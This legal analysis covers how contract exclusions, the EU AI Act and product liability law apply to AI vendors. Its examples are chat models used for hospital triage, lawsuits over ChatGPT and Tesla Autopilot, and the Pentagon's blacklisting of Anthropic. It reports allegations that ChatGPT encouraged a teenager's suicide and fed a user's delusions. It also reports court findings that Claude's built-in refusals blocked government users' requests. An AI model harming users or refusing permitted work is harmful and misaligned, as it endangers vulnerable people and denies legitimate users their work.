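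Real policies don't always fit the table. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 permits triage with human review, so it is not an exclusion. Read with paragraph 12, a policy that names triage and sets conditions for it looks like evidence that triage is part of the intended purpose. Google's Gemini terms of April 2025, which banned use in clinical practice, would have given Google a better argument that triage was not. So a developer that sets conditions for safer use in hospitals may take on heavier duties than one that bans such use. Developers will probably respond with more bans. A ban protects patients if hospitals obey it, but a hospital that ignores it will also have no advice about human review.

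### Whether nearly every chat assistant becomes high-risk

An obvious objection to paragraph 12 is that it would make nearly every chat assistant high-risk. These assistants sell because they can help with almost anything, including marking essays, comparing job applicants and assessing loan applications, which are all close to uses in Annex III. If the assistants were high-risk, their developers would have to show that they were accurate enough for purposes nobody had specified. Wang and colleagues doubt that providers can foresee most of those purposes.

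The reply is that developers control how they present their systems. A company that doesn't want the duties can exclude the uses in Annex III, provided that the exclusion is sincere and consistent with its advertising. A company that wants to sell to emergency departments can accept the duties for triage and exclude the other Annex III uses. Under the draft, a company can't earn revenue from an open-ended promise while limiting it only in the small print. This reply is convincing for the second presentation in the table, since a developer that advertises triage has chosen that use by any ordinary standard.

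The draft's position is weaker when a developer has said nothing about high-risk uses. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and a developer that advertises "help with any task" has hardly specified emergency triage. The draft also states that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but two paragraphs later it relies on foreseeability to include uses in that purpose. The Commission could answer that paragraph 12 starts from the provider's own broad claims and brings in foreseeability only afterwards. A court might accept that, but the ruling in the ActiveTwo case put the manufacturer's intention first.

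The Digital Omnibus gives critics a further argument. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the supply of certain systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and, unless the provider has adequate safeguards, systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The preamble lists usage restrictions as one possible safeguard, along with training a model to refuse and filtering its output, but the safeguards have to work. Lawmakers therefore knew how to write a rule that can apply whatever the provider intends. They included no such wording in Article 6, and a developer challenging paragraph 12 in court would surely point this out.

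Consistent exclusions could also become a formality. If every developer adds the same list of forbidden uses to its terms, manual and website, nearly all assistants avoid the duties for high-risk systems without anyone finding out whether they can triage patients. Those duties then move to the hospitals and software firms that use the assistants for excluded purposes anyway. A software firm may be able to meet them if the developer cooperates, but a hospital on its own mostly can't.

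### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, however. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules:

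| Ground for high-risk status | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| The use appears in Annex III, as triage does | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The system is a regulated product or a safety component of one | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Both dates are relevant to a triage tool that is also a medical device. The European Union has decided that such systems follow the conformity procedure for medical devices. Because Annex III includes triage, planning for the earlier date is safer.

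Systems already on sale get more time. If a firm lawfully sells the first copy of its triage system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A firm that starts two days later must comply from its first sale. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though the advantage may not last long for products built on chat models, because developers replace those models often and a new one could easily count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those sold to public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

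Until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require anyone in the example to assess the triage screen as a high-risk system. The law on medical devices may already require such an assessment. The Act also leaves compensation for injured patients to other laws, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

### South Korea, Colorado and the FDA

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to check in advance whether an AI product or service they offer is "high-impact". This means that it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in one of the areas the law lists, which include healthcare. A company that isn't sure can ask the science ministry to decide. The duty covers both developers and firms that build services on other companies' models, so the developer and the software firm in the example would each have to check, even if the brochure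 didn't mention triage. The penalties are small by European standards, and the government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and, after legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in 2025, postponed it to 30 June 2026. The 2024 version classified a system as high-risk if, in use, it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about matters such as healthcare, jobs or loans. The contract still affected the developer's duties. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses", so a use that the contract excluded would generally fall outside that duty. The developer also had to give deployers a statement of the foreseeable uses and the known harmful or inappropriate ones, which is more than the EU requires of a developer with a consistent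 exclusion. The law concerned discrimination, so a model that missed emergencies equally often in every group of patients would not have violated it.

The 2024 text also exempted chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations, if the developer had an acceptable use policy against discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption ended when the chatbot became a substantial factor in an important decision, so a usage policy could protect the developer only while people used the chatbot as a general assistant.

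The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest experience with companies that deny a medical purpose. Its rules define a medical device's intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for labelling it. The agency can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, what sales staff say, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. A developer that disclaimed triage while its staff helped emergency departments to set up the assistant would have a weak case. Since 2021 the rules have also stated that the FDA won't conclude that a company intends a new use for an approved or cleared device solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way.

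The FDA sometimes judges a product by what it does, even when the marketing avoids medical claims. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that a feature for estimating blood pressure was an unauthorised medical device. Whoop had presented the feature as a wellness tool, but the agency replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The agency relaxed its guidance on wellness products in January 2026, so it might treat the same feature more leniently now. Its reasoning is harder to apply to a chat assistant, because nothing in the assistant's design points to triage in particular. American law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis of each recommendation. Whether a nurse with a full waiting room can do that depends on the hospital as much as on the software.

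## Whether an exclusion protects the vendor when someone is harmed

A woman with chest pain comes to the emergency department in the example. The model ranks her as able to wait, the nurse accepts the ranking, and she has a heart attack in the waiting room and is left disabled. The vendor's terms forbade using the model for triage. The woman and the hospital may both have claims against the vendor, but the terms affect those claims very differently.

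### The customer and the patient

The hospital agreed to the terms. If it wants the vendor to repay what it paid the patient, a court will normally start with the contract, because two businesses can generally agree which of them bears a loss.

The patient did not agree to the exclusion. She can sue the vendor for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care, or under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. Neither claim depends on a contract with the vendor, so the hospital can't sign away her rights.

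American courts took a long time to reach this position. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a man bought a car under a contract that limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. His wife was injured when the steering failed while she was driving. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce the limit and let her recover. Most American courts now disregard such disclaimers when a defective new product injures someone, even if that person bought it.

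The same event can produce both kinds of claimant. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Because Soelberg used ChatGPT, OpenAI can try to rely on its terms against his estate. That would be harder against his mother's estate, which has sued separately in state court. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the state case was no reason to dismiss the suit by Soelberg's estate. The ruling didn't decide whether the terms protect OpenAI.

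A clause can still affect the patient's claim if it serves as a warning. If the vendor told the hospital plainly that the model misses heart attacks, and could reasonably rely on the hospital to act on this, a court might find that the vendor had given adequate warning. A paragraph about "high risk activities" that doesn't mention heart attacks is much weaker evidence that the vendor took care.

### Disclaimers in American sales law

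The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which nearly every American state has adopted, sets the rules for sales of goods. Section 2-315 creates the implied warranty of fitness, which protects a buyer who relies on the seller's judgement. This warranty would probably arise if the hospital asked for a triage tool and a salesperson recommended the model, but probably not if the hospital chose the model from a price list.

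Section 2-316 lets the seller exclude the warranty in writing, as long as the wording is conspicuous. To exclude the separate warranty that goods are of ordinary quality, the wording must mention "merchantability", although selling goods "as is" usually excludes both. A general disclaimer won't normally cancel a specific claim in the contract, such as a statement that the model detects 99% of emergencies. Buyers are less able to rely on a claim that appears only in a brochure, because many contracts state that they contain the whole agreement.

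Section 2-719 covers limits on what the buyer can recover. The parties may agree on a refund or repair as the only remedy, but the buyer regains its ordinary remedies if the agreed one fails, for example because the vendor never repairs the fault. The vendor can exclude liability for consequential losses unless the exclusion would be unconscionable. The law presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

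The hospital isn't a consumer, so it could lose a lot. It pays the vendor $35,000 a year for triage. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees and the hospital pays the patient $1 million, the hospital can recover at most $35,000 under the contract, and it or its insurer has to cover the other $965,000.

These sections apply to goods. American courts have often applied them to packaged software, but a model that runs on the vendor's computers looks more like a service. A judge could apply the UCC's rules by analogy or use general contract law, which usually implies fewer promises.

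### The English test of reasonableness

English law gives business customers more protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions are valid only if they are reasonable. In *Warranties, Limitation and Exclusion Clauses Revisited* (1999), the lawyer Harry Small advised colleagues to warn American suppliers about these limits, since the suppliers might expect the freedom they had at home.

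Small describes a 1992 dispute in which the Salvage Association sued the software company CAP over a failed accounting system. CAP's contract limited its liability to £25,000, but CAP had £5 million of insurance and had already decided to raise the limit to £1 million in future contracts. It couldn't explain the lower figure. The judge decided the case mainly on the wording of the contracts, but his view that the limit was unreasonable influenced later cases.

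*Kingsway Hall v Red Sky* (2010) is closer to the triage example because it concerned who was responsible for choosing suitable software. A London hotel bought Red Sky's management software and found problems almost immediately. It replaced the software and sued. Red Sky's standard terms limited the hotel's remedy to maintenance and support.

The High Court held that these terms were written for a customer who would study the product's operating documents, watch demonstrations and decide for itself. Red Sky hadn't supplied the documents before the sale, and the hotel had relied on its advice. The exclusion therefore didn't apply, and the judge also considered it unreasonable. He found that the software was unfit for tasks Red Sky should have known about, such as quick check-in and group bookings. He awarded the hotel £110,997.54 to cover lost profits, lost goodwill, and the cost of the software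 and extra staff.

In England, a vendor's evidence about its product can help persuade a court to uphold its exclusion. In Pinsent Masons' *Software company's liability clause was not 'reasonable', says High Court*, the lawyer Tom Greenbank advised that vendors who want the customer to bear the risk of a bad choice should give the customer a fair chance to assess the product, by demonstrating it in a setting similar to the customer's. For the chat model, that could mean giving the hospital results from live triage conversations rather than exam questions.

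A clear ban on triage would put the hospital in a weaker position than the hotel. The vendor could argue that the ban only describes what it sold and doesn't exclude any liability. English judges look at a term's effect rather than its label, but a hospital that had read the ban before buying would struggle to show that it bought the model for triage.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

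The patient's position will be strongest in the EU. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for financial losses. Whether the hospital can recover its own financial losses therefore still depends on its contract.

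Article 15 bars companies from using a contract to limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

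If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the vendor refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The hospital's mistakes don't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor can ask the hospital to contribute afterwards.

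Vendors may argue that bad advice isn't a defective product. In 2021 the EU's highest court rejected a claim by a reader who had followed a newspaper health column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the column should have said minutes. The court held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But that case concerned printed advice under the old directive. A triage system is software whose function is to rank patients, so a faulty ranking looks much more like a product failing to work.

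Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. One private party normally can't sue another directly under a directive, so in a country that missed the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility along the supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring back such rules.

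### When the user broke the terms

Vendors' common defence, that the user caused the harm by breaking the terms, is weak if they could have foreseen the misuse. California's standard jury instructions excuse a manufacturer completely only if the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause. For more ordinary misuse, the jury can divide responsibility between those at fault. The EU directive's preamble treats some lapses of concentration as foreseeable, which would help a patient harmed after a nurse clicked "accept" at the end of a night shift.

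Banning triage in its terms helps a vendor show that it warned the hospital, but also shows that it foresaw that use, which makes it harder to claim that it couldn't have. That claim is better suited to cases where a user hides a planned crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI defended itself in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University partly by saying that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned.

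### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. They sued OpenAI in August 2025. The original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* included claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. The family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

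In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company relied on terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The terms also said that use of the service was "at your sole risk".

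Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). He also alleged that OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm (Futurism, *Terms of Service*).

The reply is strong if the allegations are true. OpenAI controlled both the terms and the chatbot's behaviour, so it could have made ChatGPT end conversations that the terms forbade. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if the chats showed that Adam had worked hard to defeat safeguards that would have stopped most people. The terms are also a poor guide to what ordinary users expect, since few teenagers read them. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the family's product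 claim rests partly on those expectations.

The contract may not bind everyone in the case. California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and Adam's parents are suing both on his behalf and for their own loss. OpenAI's terms are therefore more convincing as evidence about Adam's conduct than as a promise not to sue.

The case is now one of 13 lawsuits over harm linked to ChatGPT that a judge coordinated in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). That month, Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* noted that the court in *Raine* hadn't yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves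 leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

An earlier Florida case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, also ended without a decision on these questions. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company behind his chatbot. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says the court treated the app as a product at an early stage and let claims against an upstream technology provider proceed. Mondaq says the product question remained open. The case settled before a higher court resolved that question. The ruling on the upstream provider matters most for the hospital's patient, because the model's developer is upstream of the firm that built the nurse's screen.

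Newer lawsuits concern medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned how she should reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI could point to its terms in both cases because the people harmed seem to have used ChatGPT themselves, but it couldn't use that argument against a patient who had never seen the triage screen.

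### Tesla and a limit in the manual

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver. He had been using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and roads with limited access, but they could turn it on elsewhere.

In September 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards to confine driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, known as their operational design domain. The board investigates accidents but can't order companies to change their products. Tesla later told the board that these limits didn't apply to driver-assistance systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. A vendor that leaves the hospital to judge suitability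 takes much the same position.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had bought the car or agreed to anything in its manual.

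Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct.

The trial court left the award in place, and Tesla appealed. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal in July 2026. They want the court to overturn the verdict or apply a Florida rule that limits punitive damages to three times compensation. If the court calculated that limit from the $43 million in compensation assigned to Tesla, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had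 stalled in March.

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver ignored the manual and was mostly at fault. It doesn't establish a general duty to build every limit into a product. The jury also heard how Tesla had promoted Autopilot, so the missing road restriction may not have decided the case. Two California juries had cleared Tesla in other Autopilot trials in 2023.

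In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls, after the road-safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's existing safeguards might not prevent misuse. A model vendor may have an easier fix, which is to train the model to refuse. If the vendor's terms ban triage but its model readily assigns urgency levels, a jury could ask why the vendor didn't do that.

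### Why a vendor may prefer not to test

A bad test result can count against a vendor that ignores it, but a good result, or a bad one that leads to repairs, can show that the vendor took care. A vendor that bans triage without testing does have less to hand over in a lawsuit. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) warns that even companies that win may first have to hand over internal tests and risk assessments.

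Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million, and the model has a one in four chance of containing a flaw that will cause $20 million of harm to patients. The expected harm is $5 million, so the test is worth its cost to society if it would find the flaw and the vendor could repair it cheaply. But if patients can prove enough to recover only 30% of their losses, the vendor expects to pay $1.5 million in damages, so it saves $500,000 by not testing.

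If stronger liability rules let patients recover 80% of their losses, the vendor expects to pay $4 million. Testing then costs less, as long as the repair costs less than $8 million. But a ban in the terms could cost the vendor no more than testing. If it kept half the hospitals from using the model for triage, the vendor would expect to pay only $2 million, which is the price of the test before any repair, and patients would still suffer $2.5 million of expected harm. Making it easier to sue therefore doesn't guarantee that a vendor will test.

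Different liability rules affect the choice in different ways:

| Rule | Effect on the vendor's reasons to test |
|---|---|
| Punitive damages for knowingly ignoring a danger | Discourages testing if the vendor expects to keep selling after a bad result |
| A duty to warn of dangers the vendor should have known about | Encourages testing, because ignorance is no excuse |
| Liability without fault | Encourages tests that prevent injuries, though having tested carefully is no defence |
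| Enforcement of broad exclusions against customers | Discourages testing, because customers bear more of the loss |
| An English-style reasonableness test | Encourages the vendor to share evidence with customers |

The EU directive gives vendors a mixed incentive to test their systems. A vendor can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Refusing to test doesn't help with this defense, because the vendor's own ignorance isn't enough. But the vendor's duty to disclose covers evidence at its disposal, so a vendor that ran no tests has no test results to disclose.

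Courts can also presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, this presumption could help patients when a provider has skipped the required tests. It would help them less against a vendor that had stayed outside those rules by consistently excluding triage.

Kierans and colleagues think that documentation can benefit companies as well as the public. American judges can use voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework, to decide what reasonable care requires, and a company can be liable for skipping a precaution even if its whole industry skips it. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats didn't have one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo at risk. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that skipped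 a cheap test because its competitors skipped it too.

They also cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records could reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence applies only partly to AI. A nuclear operator can't run a reactor without producing safety records, but the vendor of a chat model can forbid a use without producing any. Insurers could change that by charging more for untested models.

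American law keeps some safety work from being used as evidence in court. Judges generally can't admit repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Many states also keep hospitals' internal reviews of medical care confidential. A similar rule for vendors' tests would remove one reason not to run them, but it would also hide evidence from injured patients, who might have no other way to prove that the vendor knew about the problem.

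### What the woman in the waiting room could recover

The patient would probably sue the hospital first, since it chose the system and employed the nurse. The hospital couldn't rely on an admission form that waived the patient's right to sue for negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign.

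In California, she could also sue the vendor for negligence or a defective product. She would have to show that the ranking caused her injury, which would be difficult if an earlier examination wouldn't have saved her heart. Suppose a jury awards her $600,000 for care and lost earnings and $400,000 for suffering, and finds the hospital 70% responsible and the vendor 30%. She could normally collect all of the $600,000 from the vendor but only 30% of the $400,000, so the vendor could have to pay up to $720,000 despite its ban. It could then seek a contribution from the hospital.

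In England, she could claim the full amount from either of them if both had been negligent, and the 1977 Act would stop the vendor from excluding its liability for her injury. A claim that didn't require proof of fault would be less certain, because the British statute on defective products dates from 1987 and it isn't clear that it covers software on a vendor's computers.

If national law has implemented the EU directive, she could claim full compensation from the software firm that made the triage screen, or from the model's developer if a defect in the model had made the screen defective. If the hospital had built the screen itself, it might count as a manufacturer too. The developer's best defence would be that a general chat model isn't defective merely because it can't triage patients, especially if the developer had banned that use everywhere and trained the model to refuse. The developer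 would have trouble arguing this if its sales staff had helped set up the screen.

If the hospital had agreed to an indemnity, the vendor could still recover from it what the vendor paid the patient. Article 15 of the directive protects only the injured person, and English courts have also let businesses agree which of them will ultimately pay for an injury, provided that the victim can still get compensation. The vendor would then depend on the hospital's ability to pay.

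The ban might hurt the hospital most. The patient's lawyer could show the jury that the vendor had forbidden triage, and that the hospital had accepted this in writing but connected the model to the emergency desk anyway. A hospital with careful test results could at least explain why it thought the screen was safe.

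## When a government customer refuses the vendor's restrictions

A hospital that dislikes a vendor's ban on using its model for triage can ask for different terms or buy another model. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon went further and declared the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it could do so.

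### From negotiation to blacklisting

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of it undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms were looser than commercial customers' and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. An autonomous weapon here is one where the model picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and fires.

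The Pentagon didn't treat these bans as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all of Anthropic's restrictions with an any-lawful-use term, which lets the customer use a system for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use term in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

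On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

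Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two statutes. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

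### Two bans with different reasons

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a separate reason for each ban. The company said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a judgement about suitability. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, which is a moral judgement. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei also raised a concern about suitability for surveillance, because he worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A more accurate model would address that concern but leave the moral objection in place.

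Neither party could determine Claude's reliability alone. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and where the model tends to fail, but it can't see the military's prompts and doesn't know the weapon, its sensors or the rules for opening fire. The Pentagon has that operational information, and together with its cloud suppliers it already tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real use before approving it.

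Showing that a weapon very rarely mistakes a civilian for a target could take tens of thousands of realistic trials, as with missed emergencies in triage. Only the military has the test ranges and classified data to run them. Until it does, Anthropic's ban is a sensible default, though a good result would remove most of the reason for it. Lin's order gives no error rate for Claude in such a role, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's claim that the model isn't ready.

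Anthropic has no special knowledge of what rights Americans should have against surveillance. The Pentagon isn't a neutral judge, since the ban would limit its own power. In a democracy, Congress and the courts normally set the limits on surveillance.

According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If such surveillance is illegal, Anthropic's ban on it would not restrict the Pentagon any further, because a contract term allowing any lawful use already excludes it.

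Anthropic answered that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully buy phone location records and collect public posts for everyone in a city, then have a model combine them into a profile of each resident. Anthropic could call this mass surveillance even if no court had found it unlawful, but under an any-lawful-use term, only its legality would matter.

Anthropic can decide what it is willing to sell without being the best judge of what the law should allow. The harder question is what the government may do to a company that refuses.

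### Two statutes, two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
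| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole case for the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the decision. According to the memo, the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms.

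The main technical concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that many software suppliers could attempt the same thing, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. She also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and that nothing showed Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures.

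Her ruling went against the designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its AI suppliers, so she didn't require it to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The best-documented example in Lin's order concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

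Katsas also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract covered a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that this was the January operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

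The majority read the statute's verbs broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry association, explains that the court took "manipulate" to mean skilfully control and "deny" to mean decline to grant. A company could therefore be a supply chain risk without any bad motive. Anthropic can't switch off a deployed model, but the court gave this little weight because the military can't keep old models forever and Anthropic shapes each new one through training.

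The technical facts in the two rulings are largely compatible, even though the rulings sound as if they describe different products. Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and surveillance were purely contractual, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Claude's training can still make it refuse other requests, and the majority was concerned that Anthropic could train more of its preferences into later versions.

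### Speech or contract terms

Both courts inferred the government's motive from the order of events. Lin concluded that the government was reacting to Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's position, because the punishment came the next day and Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without trouble. The appeals court attributed the punishment to Anthropic's refusal to accept the new term, which it followed, since the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without trouble.

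The timing can't show which court was right, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal. The better evidence for the appeals court's view is that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, a point quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). For Lin's view, it is the memo, which lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons for the designation. She was also judging much broader measures, and a contract dispute is a more believable reason for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems than for the whole federal government to have to stop using it.

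### Judge Henderson's dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the appeals panel, thought the majority had misread section 4713. The word "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as covering only subversive acts carried out by deception. She thought Congress had not meant to include a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She didn't address the question of free speech.

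Her worry about breadth is reasonable. Under the majority's definitions, a company that sells the Pentagon office software and suspends unpaid accounts also controls its product in a way that denies its use. The statute also requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But the majority accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's use of Claude, so these requirements may not restrain a Secretary much.

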